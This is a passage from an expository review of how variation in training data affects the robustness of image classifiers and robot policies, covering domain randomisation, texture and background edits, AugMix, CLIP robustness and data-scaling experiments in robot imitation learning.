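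Too much variation still does harm. The extra training may require too much computation, given the increase from three simulated years to a hundred, and Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a policy trained from scratch on wide enough ranges would never succeed often enough to learn. A policy that does learn may be too cautious, because it has to allow for conditions it will never meet.

### When a good simulator is enough

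Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, challenged the assumption that legged robots need to be trained with randomised physics. They used Laikago, a four-legged robot to which an earlier team had been unable to transfer policies directly from simulation. Xie's team trained policies to trot and pace in simulation with every physical parameter fixed, and the policies walked on the real robot without further training.

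The policies tolerated larger errors than the simulator was likely to contain. In simulation, a trotting robot stayed upright with 9 kg of extra weight and with delays of up to 17 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was accurate to within about 5%, and the real delay was below 4 milliseconds. The real robot, while trotting, carried 10 kg of extra weight and tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds.

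Xie and colleagues traced the earlier failure to two design choices. The previous team's controller did not receive an estimate of the body's velocity, and its motors pulled stiffly towards their target angles. With soft motors, the leg gives way if a foot lands earlier than expected, so a timing error does less damage. When Xie and colleagues removed the velocity estimate from the pacing policy, or stiffened the motors of the trotting one, transfer failed even with randomised mass, inertia, motor strength and delay. They concluded that randomisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for this robot.

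Randomising the physics in training also had drawbacks. With the good design, a trotting policy trained with random physics reached 0.9 metres per second, while one trained without it reached 1.1. With the two poor designs, randomisation more than doubled the delay the robot could tolerate but generally reduced the weight it could carry and the sideways push it could withstand. When the researchers randomised delay alone, up to 20 milliseconds, the tolerable delay rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the robot. They therefore advise engineers to find out which parameters a policy is sensitive to and to randomise only those.

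There are good reasons not to extend this result to robots in general. The robot hand also had a calibrated simulator, but without randomisation it managed a median of zero turns. Contact between soft fingers and a block is harder to model than contact between four feet and a floor. When Akkaya and colleagues improved their model of the hand's tendons, performance rose significantly, but they kept randomising and used the improved simulator as a better starting point for variation.

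The policies in Xie's experiments also had no memory, which may partly explain the loss of speed. The experiments with the arm and the hand both suggest that a policy with memory would lose less, but Xie and colleagues did not try one. They also added random deviations to every action during training, and the policies may have gained some of their tolerance by learning to recover from these.

Xie and colleagues accept several of these limits. They mention one walking robot that needed a separate model of its motors and another that needed random delays, and they expect a wider gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping. Their advice also fits one of Peng's results. Peng and colleagues tested four groups of parameters separately and found that timing was one of the two that mattered most, and Xie and colleagues would still have randomised timing. The two teams disagree mainly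 about what to do when nobody knows which parameters matter. Randomising all of them is slower and may make the robot cautious, while randomising a few is safe only if the engineer has found the right ones.

### What a successful robot proves

The Laikago experiments show why a demonstration needs a control group. If Xie's team had followed common practice and randomised the physics from the start, the robot would probably have walked, and they could easily have credited the randomisation when in fact the velocity estimate and the soft motors had made the difference. Jakobi's sixty successful runs and Tobin's 38 successful grasps, considered on their own, leave the same doubt about what caused the success. A working robot shows that the whole combination of simulator, sensors, network and motor settings was good enough for the task. Showing that randomisation was necessary requires a trial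 without it in which the robot fails.

Even the trials with controls are small. Andrychowicz and colleagues' best-known policy completed 50 turns in one trial and one turn in another, so an average over ten trials is a rough estimate. The difference between averages of 13 and 0 is too large to be due to this variation, but the difference between 13 and 8.5 may not be. They also trained only one policy for each row of their comparison. Policies trained in the same way can differ by chance, and more trials with the same policy would not reveal that difference.

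Physical robots also change over time. The hand changed between 2018 and 2019, and the unaltered 2018 policy lost most of its skill. Results from trials run months apart, such as those comparing the hand's policies with and without memory, can therefore reflect repairs as well as differences in training.

Most of these trials also used one robot in one laboratory, with one true value for each friction, mass and delay. Success shows that the policy can handle those values, even if it trained on thousands of others. Peng's crisp packet added a second set of values, and Tobin's detector had to find the tin of Spam among other groceries that it had not trained on. A broader test would need many real rooms and many copies of the robot, which is expensive, and avoiding that expense was a major reason for training in simulation.

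## Experiments with altered photographs

Editing a photograph costs far less than testing a robot in another room, and a photograph, unlike a rendered scene, shows something real. Researchers can repaint an object's surface, move the object to another background or add noise, then check whether a network still recognises it. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as the one in Madan's experiments.

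### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used *style transfer*, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

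The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an elephant keeps its outline but has brushstrokes in place of its skin, so texture no longer predicts the category. To check this, they trained a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ordinary photographs but 10% of stylised ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylised images.

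That ResNet-50's share of shape choices on the pictures with conflicting cues was 81%. The researchers had made the test pictures with a different style-transfer program, so the network could not have succeeded just by adapting to the quirks of one program.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the average precision of an object detector built on each network.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Object detection |
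|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary ones again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 percentage points, but training on a mix of the two recovered most of the loss. The slight gain in the last row may come from extra training, since that network was trained on twice as many images and then for 60 more passes through the ordinary ones.

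Later researchers have disputed how to measure reliance on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture from the conflicting pictures substantially raised shape scores across 86 networks, although the objects' shapes and the networks were unchanged. For ordinary networks, the rise was as large as the one stylised training produced on the original test. A network may therefore score higher because it uses texture less, without having learned any more about shape.

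*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) introduces a redesigned benchmark on which a standard ResNet-50 has a texture score of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original claim, using experiments that suppress features in a controlled way. These results weaken the claim that a network trained on repainted images sees objects as people do, but they don't overturn the finding that repainting the images changes how the network responds when shape and texture disagree.

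### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified 40% to 50% of complete photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so they could evidently use the background as a shortcut.

To test how much networks depend on the background, the researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one test set, the new background came from the same class, so a fish might move from one stretch of water to another. In a second set, it came from a random class, so the fish might end up on a road. Because both sets contain the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

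The researchers also trained networks on the pasted pictures. The first three training sets in the table are the same size, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Pasted, same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
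| Pasted, random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary, four times as many | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 43.6 |

Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5% and eliminated the difference between the two pasted test sets. It decorrelated the background from the class without changing the number of images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by nearly 13 points, but it also fell by 11 points for the network trained on same-class backgrounds. Most of the loss thus seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted pictures rather than from giving up the information in the background.

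In the last row, training on four times as many ordinary photographs gave higher accuracy than randomising backgrounds did, even on images with random backgrounds. This complicates the case for variation. However, the network's accuracy still fell by 14 points when the background no longer matched the object, so the extra photographs improved recognition without removing its reliance on backgrounds.

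A background chosen to mislead can also do more harm than average accuracy shows. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories depended less on backgrounds. It lost 6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 14 for the network trained on nine classes. The researchers found that neither finer categories nor more images explained much of this difference.

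Newer methods build background swapping into ordinary training. *ForAug* (2025) describes a program that sometimes keeps the original photograph and otherwise cuts out the object, resizes it, smooths its edges and pastes it at a random position on a background. The background can be the object's own, another from the same class or one from any class. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) presents a similar technique, AutoBackSwap, and states its central assumption that only the foreground determines the label.

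Removing an object from a photograph leaves a hole in the background. *ForAug* fills it by *inpainting*, which invents content to match the surroundings. Xiao's team avoided inpainting by neural networks because a generative model can carry over correlations from its own training data. For example, it might fill a gap on a flower with an insect, and the supposedly empty background would then reveal the label. The team instead filled the holes with copied strips of background, which look cruder but cannot add an object that was not already there. Any use of generative models for augmentation carries the same risk, because the backgrounds they produce may not vary independently of the label.

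### Noise, blur and fog

Corruptions such as noise are easier to vary than backgrounds because a program can add them without locating the object. They also let researchers test directly whether training on some variations prepares a network for others.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 categories. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. Two of the distortions, *salt-and-pepper noise* (which turns random pixels black or white) and *uniform noise* (which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount), look much alike to people. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at about chance level on uniform noise.

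Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. The researchers trained networks on eight kinds, leaving out one of the two types of noise. The networks had high accuracy on all eight, but only 11% to 14% on the omitted noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

A year later, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, reported a much better result on unfamiliar corruptions. Their program makes three altered copies of each photograph, putting each copy through one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colours. It blends the copies using random weights $w_i$ and then blends the result with the original:

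$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

Here $\text{chain}_i$ is the sequence of operations for copy $i$, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blending allows many combinations without letting the picture drift too far from the original. Training also penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and two of its altered versions. With $p$ standing for the network's predicted probabilities, the loss is

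$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}\big(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{augmix1}};\, p_{\text{augmix2}}\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the label $y$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they diverge. $\lambda$ sets its weight in the total loss.

Hendrycks's team tested AugMix on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test set with 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. They removed every AugMix operation that overlapped with these corruptions. AugMix lowered the corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100, and lowered the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding stylised photographs lowered the corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

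Further tests on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier, measured the effect of each part of the method. Random sequences of operations alone reduced error on corrupted pictures from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the copies as well reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for inconsistent predictions reduced it to 11.2%. The random sequences therefore accounted for well over half of the improvement.

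### Similar and dissimilar corruptions

Training on eight distortions gave almost no protection against a ninth, yet AugMix helped with many corruptions that training had excluded. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) attributes this apparent conflict to the fact that training can exclude a corruption by name but still include changes that resemble it. For example, shifting several copies of a photograph sideways and blending them produces an image that looks like motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes of this kind did much better on motion blur, while those trained with colour changes did not improve.

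To measure resemblance, the researchers recorded how an alteration changes the average activity in the last hidden layer of a trained network. If $f(a)$ is this change for an augmentation $a$ and $f(c)$ is the change for a corruption $c$, their distance is

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a}\,\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The minimum is taken over a large sample of the alterations that the training program can produce, so the distance is small if even a few of them resemble the corruption. Mintun's team trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations closer to the corruption tended to produce lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

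The researchers used the minimum because a few similar examples can be enough for coverage. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and one type of noise, error on the noise stayed low until the noise's share of the training images fell close to zero.

The researchers then created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network would have about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives the percentage error rate and, in brackets, the improvement over ordinary training on the same set.

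| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment, a combination of alterations found by automatic search | 55.0 (3.1) | 55.7 (2.0) |
| Stylised photographs | 52.4 (5.7) | 55.8 (1.9) |
| AugMix | 49.2 (8.9) | 52.4 (5.3) |
| Patch Gaussian, noise in random squares | 49.3 (8.8) | 56.6 (1.1) |

Patch Gaussian did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C. On a new set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, it lost nearly all its advantage, while AugMix kept about 60%. Networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new set, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

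These results suggest that a network becomes robust to alterations close to those it has seen, rather than to alterations in general. A broader program such as AugMix therefore covers more of them. Which alterations count as close depends on the network, which may be why two noises that look alike to people were so different to the networks trained on them. The distance measure is imperfect. It correlated poorly with errors on changes in brightness, and it placed one of the new noises far from the old ones even though every augmentation method improved performance on that noise.

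AugMix's remaining 5.3 points may reflect broader robustness, or similarities that the measure did not capture. Mintun and colleagues recommend that researchers hold out dissimilar corruptions for a final test, much as they hold out photographs. The question still matters in practice because augmentation is a dominant approach to handling corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

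### Classes that lose when the average improves

Random cropping is one of the most common augmentations. For each training image, the program selects a random part, often as little as 8% of the area, and enlarges it. In 2022 Balestriero and colleagues found that strong cropping improved average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on some classes by as much as 20%.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the harm to particular classes to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The network therefore learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, which is wrong for photographs in ImageNet's separate wheel class. The earlier team had switched off strong cropping for the classes it harmed, but this did not help.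 On this account, it failed because the misleading crops come from the photographs of cars, not those of wheels. When Kirichenko's team adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the network wrongly predicted, accuracy on the harmed classes rose by 2.5%.

Some of the reported harm was due to the labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, so a network can be marked wrong for correctly naming another object in the picture. The researchers therefore compared accuracy under the original labels and under a later set in which human annotators had approved every plausible answer. For the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most under the original labels, the average drop shrank from 5% to 1%. For "barn spider", strong cropping lowered accuracy from 63% to 47% under the original labels but gave the best accuracy under the new ones. However, 37 classes lost more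 than 4% even under the new labels.

Cropping did harm here because some altered images no longer matched their labels, whereas every added label in the regression example was correct. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine two photographs. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method that reduced the differences between classes on five datasets. An average does not show losses in individual classes, so a trainer who cares about particular classes has to check each one.

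### Plain training and large pretrained models

Researchers have also designed training methods for unfamiliar kinds of image. In *domain generalisation*, a network is trained on several domains, such as sketches and product photographs, and then tested on another, such as pictures from wildlife cameras. Many of these methods are designed to make the network compute the same features in every domain.

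Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experiments had made domain generalisation methods look better than they were. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a test bed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final model. Plain training, which pools the domains and minimises the average loss, matched the best published results when carefully implemented.

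However, plain training in DomainBed also included variation. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) describes the usual set-up, in which every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses the same data augmentation. The comparison suggests that specialised methods added little to the combination of training on several domains, augmentation and pretraining, but it cannot show how much each of those three contributed.

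Pretraining has since grown enormously, and benchmark scores have risen with it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined methods based on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions, typically from at least 400 million pairs. Before any further training, they measured how well each test image already matched its own label:

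$$\text{AlignmentScore}(I, T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Here $f_I(I)$ is the model's list of numbers for the image, and $f_T(T)$ is its list for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The score is higher when the two lists point in similar directions. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was almost zero on the images with the lowest scores and almost perfect on those with the highest. The score predicted accuracy much better than the presence of a similar-looking picture in the pretraining data did.

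The researchers then divided five DomainBed datasets at an alignment score of 0.21. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because too many were wrongly labelled, and those above 0.4, because they often contained the written name of the object. On well-aligned images, recent methods sometimes outperformed a model trained on the test domain. On badly aligned images, all the methods did poorly, and the recent ones were no better than older ones.

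High scores on unfamiliar domains may therefore reflect an ability that pretraining supplied and fine-tuning preserved. The evidence for this has weaknesses. An image may have a low alignment score because the object is small or obscure, which would make it hard under any training. Teterwak and colleagues also chose 0.21 as the cutoff because accuracy began to rise there, which partly explains the contrast between the two groups. Still, if varied fine-tuning data reliably taught these models features that pretraining had missed, accuracy should have improved on the badly aligned images.

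### From edited images to real changes

Edited photographs give unusually direct evidence of cause. If a network recognises a fish in water but fails when a program moves the same fish to a road, the edit caused the failure. To show that the road was responsible, researchers must also control for the editing itself, so Xiao's team compared two sets of pasted pictures. For a similar purpose, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, includes controls that show each cut-out object on black, white and random noise, so that no result depends on one artificial background.

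Some edits change more than the intended feature. For example, replacing texture by style transfer also changes colours and fine edges. Networks trained only on stylised photographs were more robust to almost every distortion in the original tests but less robust to blur, which Geirhos and colleagues suggest may be due to the sharp detail in paintings. It is therefore hard to tell whether the gains in robustness came from relying on shape or from exposure to unusual fine detail.

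Even when an edit changes only the intended feature, the experiment measures the effect of that one change at a frequency the experimenter chose. With random backgrounds, a fish is as likely to appear on a road as in water, but the fish in photographs given to a deployed model will usually be in water. Xiao's ordinarily trained network needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly, so ignoring backgrounds could reduce accuracy where they remain informative. Outside experiments, several features also tend to change at once, and a model that is robust to each change separately may not be robust to the combination.

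Mintun's team mention two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. They suggest both could be right if the artificial corruptions resembled the real ones in one study but not in the other. To apply this explanation, a trainer would have to find out what the real corruptions look like by collecting photographs from the places where the network will be used.

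## Studies of real data collected in many places

Data gathered in many real places vary without anyone planning it, in features such as the height of the tables or the marks a scanner leaves on an image. But each source has its own cameras, rooms and mixture of tasks or patients, so a model may learn to recognise the source and use it to guess the answer.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

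Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether networks that withstand artificial changes also withstand natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered existing photographs with noise, blur or simulated weather, while others used unaltered pictures collected separately. For example, ImageNetV2 is a second test set made by repeating the original collection procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles.

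Networks that do better on ordinary ImageNet photographs usually do better on the new pictures too, so a rise in accuracy on the new pictures does not by itself show greater robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new one. Ordinary networks that score $x$ on the standard test typically have accuracy $\beta(x)$ on the new one. If ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new one, a network that scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

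Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNetV2 across the networks, at 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which make the small pixel changes that cause the most mistakes, the correlation was −0.05. Augmentation did help on one natural test, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where AugMix combined with another augmentation program gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation protects against changes similar to those it produces, since paintings, like many augmented images, differ from ordinary photographs in colour and texture.

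The networks that did best across several natural tests had trained on much larger and more varied datasets, but their gains were small and uneven. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness. This part of the study is observational, since Taori and colleagues compared finished networks that differed in design, labels and quantity of data at once.

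To test the effect of quantity, they also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, or on only some of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. More photographs from the same source thus made networks more accurate but not more robust, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

### Why CLIP was robust

ImageNet networks typically lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the original models of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, lost about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of this smaller drop: the number of training images (400 million), the source of those images, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the training loss. They ruled out the number of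 images based on earlier experiments such as Taori's.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text and another to predict the usual class labels from the same photographs. The network trained with text was about as robust as an ordinary ImageNet network. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images. Captions help only indirectly, by letting developers use varied web pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

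The experiment is good evidence that captions are not the cause, but weaker evidence that variety is, because web pictures differ from ImageNet's in many other ways. For example, they might include pictures very like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this possibility by removing the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, and training new models on the rest. Despite having less training data, these models performed almost as well as the original and generalised far better than comparable ImageNet networks.

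Close matches therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage, but coverage in a broader sense still might. Removing the training drawings that most resemble the test drawings can still leave many others, from which a model could learn what drawings are like.

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Fang's. They pretrained networks on different image collections, fine-tuned them, and measured robustness mainly on photographs from wildlife cameras. The quantity of pretraining data affected robustness most, while the diversity of the images, the domains they came from and the choice of classes had much less effect. For example, robustness did not change when they used a quarter as many ImageNet classes with four times as many images of each.

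The comparison of classes directly tested the effect of variety with the quantity of data held fixed, and its result counts against the idea that more variety in pretraining always makes a network more robust. However, the evidence comes mainly from one kind of photograph. The two results on quantity can both be right, because these networks were trained further on the task itself after pretraining, whereas Taori's team reduced the data from which networks first learned the task.

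### More rooms or more demonstrations

Web photographs rarely come with a count of the places they show, but roboticists who collect their own data can count the places and decide how many recordings to take in each. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports a large experiment of this kind. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate a task and a policy learns to reproduce their actions. The demonstrators in this experiment used a hand-held gripper with a camera, which they could carry from room to room.

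The two tasks were to pick up a bottle, pour from it into a mug and set the bottle on a coaster, and to pick up a computer mouse and place it on its pad, facing forwards. For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations in 32 environments, each with a different bottle or mouse, and kept a little over 110 usable demonstrations per environment. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, using all or part of the demonstrations from each. They then tested each policy on a real robot in eight new environments, with two new objects and five attempts in each. To keep the scoring fair, testers ran the policies in shuffled order from identical starting positions.

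The design lets readers compare policies trained on nearly the same number of demonstrations. The first four rows of the table each use about 450 demonstrations, and the last uses about 3,600. A score of 1 means every step was perfect.

| Environments, each with its own object | Share of demonstrations used | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | half | 0.64 | 0.57 |
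| 16 | a quarter | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | an eighth | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 32 | all | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many environments raised the score by 0.18 on one task and 0.46 on the other. Recording eight times as many demonstrations in the same 32 environments raised it by only about 0.1. Lighting, background, clutter and the objects themselves all changed together, so any mixture of them could have caused the gain from more environments. The researchers accepted this because conditions also change together in ordinary use.

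They summarised the results with a *power law*,

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha},$$

where $Y$ is the shortfall from a perfect score and $X$ is the number of environments. On this basis they predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 environments to reach a score of 0.99. They left the prediction for others to check, and there is reason to doubt it. Fitting the formula to their published scores gives an $\alpha$ of about −0.68, which means that each doubling should reduce the shortfall by 38%. The actual reductions from one doubling to the next were 2%, 28%, 28%, 53% and 62%. Six points that bend away from the fitted line are a weak basis for a prediction so far beyond the data, though they do show a steady benefit up to 32 environments.

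The practical advice was to collect data in as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. Four people following this advice collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new environments, although the success rate in a single environment was sometimes as low as 60%.

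This recipe also depended on pretraining, evidently because 32 environments were enough to adapt a trained visual network but not to train a new one. With half the pouring data from all 32 environments, a policy scored 0.90 when its visual network was pretrained on other images and 0.03 when that network was trained from scratch.

### A hundred homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested more places with longer tasks. The model, built at the company Physical Intelligence, is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It controls wheeled robots with two arms, which put dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket in three real homes that were not in the training data.

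To measure the effect of variety, the team trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations and tested them in furnished mock rooms. They set the length of training so that every model saw the same number of distinct samples, which makes this another experiment with quantity held fixed. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained in the test rooms, so unfamiliar surroundings no longer reduced its performance much.

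However, the count of locations covers only the data from wheeled robots. All these models had first trained on data from other robots, including arms mounted in many other homes, so even the model with three locations had probably trained on data from far more. When Black and colleagues skipped this earlier training, performance was much worse. It was worse even for a model that had trained in the test rooms, which suggests that models gained general skill from the other data as well as familiarity with different homes.

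In the full version of π0.5, 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework. Leaving out data from other robots, whether recorded in homes or laboratories, made the model significantly worse. Leaving out web images and text did not clearly affect performance on household tasks, but made the model worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

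### Useful and harmful variety in demonstrations

In *π0.5* and the 32-environment experiment, the researchers varied the places and kept the tasks the same. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared variety in scenes with variety in skills. They started from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings from one type of robot, and made three pretraining sets of equal size, each a tenth of the whole:

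- all the recordings from a random tenth of the scenes, such as a particular kitchen counter;
- the recordings of the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests;
- a random tenth of the recordings of every task.

After identical fine-tuning, the three models had average scores of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 on four real tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich. The model trained on the third set did best even though only 59% of that set's recordings used the skills needed in the tests, compared with 71% of the second set's. The choice of recordings affected the score about as much as a tenfold increase in quantity, which raised it from 0.47 to 0.58.

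Shi and colleagues conclude that scenes matter more than skills for robustness, because the model trained on few scenes fell furthest behind when they added distractions or changed the objects and surroundings. The evidence for this ranking is less clear than that for variety in general. In the test with new objects and surroundings, the best model scored 0.13 higher than the model trained on few scenes and 0.08 higher than the model trained on few skills. Leaving out a scene probably also left out some of the tasks performed there, so the data with few scenes may have lacked both kinds of variety.

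Shi and colleagues also found that differences in speed between demonstrations made learning harder. Suppose two people carry a slice of bread along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. The policy has to predict the next fixed stretch of movement from the current image, but the correct prediction differs between the two demonstrations even when the image is the same. The policy cannot learn to ignore speed, because speed changes the target rather than an irrelevant feature of the input. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the usual speed for each image and used it to retime the demonstrations. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53 without any new recordings.

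A model pretrained on AgiBot World, which covers one type of robot, adapted to a different real robot about as well as a model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 types. Their average scores were 0.43 and 0.38, respectively. This shows that a model can adapt to a different robot without pretraining on many types, but it does not isolate the effect of robot variety, because the two collections also differ in size, quality and tasks.

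### When the scene gives away the task

Open X-Embodiment combines datasets that different groups collected separately. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this makes the combined dataset less useful than its million or more recordings suggest. Each component dataset has little variety and overlaps little with the others. Of about 182,000 task instructions, only 165 occur in more than one component.

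Xing and colleagues placed three policies trained on this collection in a simulated scene and instructed them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one component. All three consistently went to pick up a can of cola, a task found only in another component. If every recording at a certain counter shows someone picking up a can, a policy can predict the movement from the counter alone. Ignoring the instruction then doesn't increase the training error, but it makes the policy fail when it is asked to pick up a spoon at that counter.

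To describe this, Xing and colleagues treat the task as a variable $u$ and an irrelevant factor, such as camera viewpoint, as a variable $v$. They measure the link between the two by normalised mutual information,

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)},$$

where $I(u,v)$ is how much knowing one variable reveals about the other, and the entropy $H$ is how much there is to know about each. For two equally large components with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they show that

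$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the four entropies of task and viewpoint within the two components. If each component has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals the component, but this only narrows eight tasks down to four, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose between them.

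The formula can make variety look more useful than it is. With one task and four viewpoints in each component, the measure falls to one half, yet the viewpoint still determines the task completely. Adding viewpoints to a component breaks the shortcut only if some of them also occur in the other component. Xing and colleagues' second result covers this overlap, since their upper limit on the link falls to zero as the components approach full overlap.

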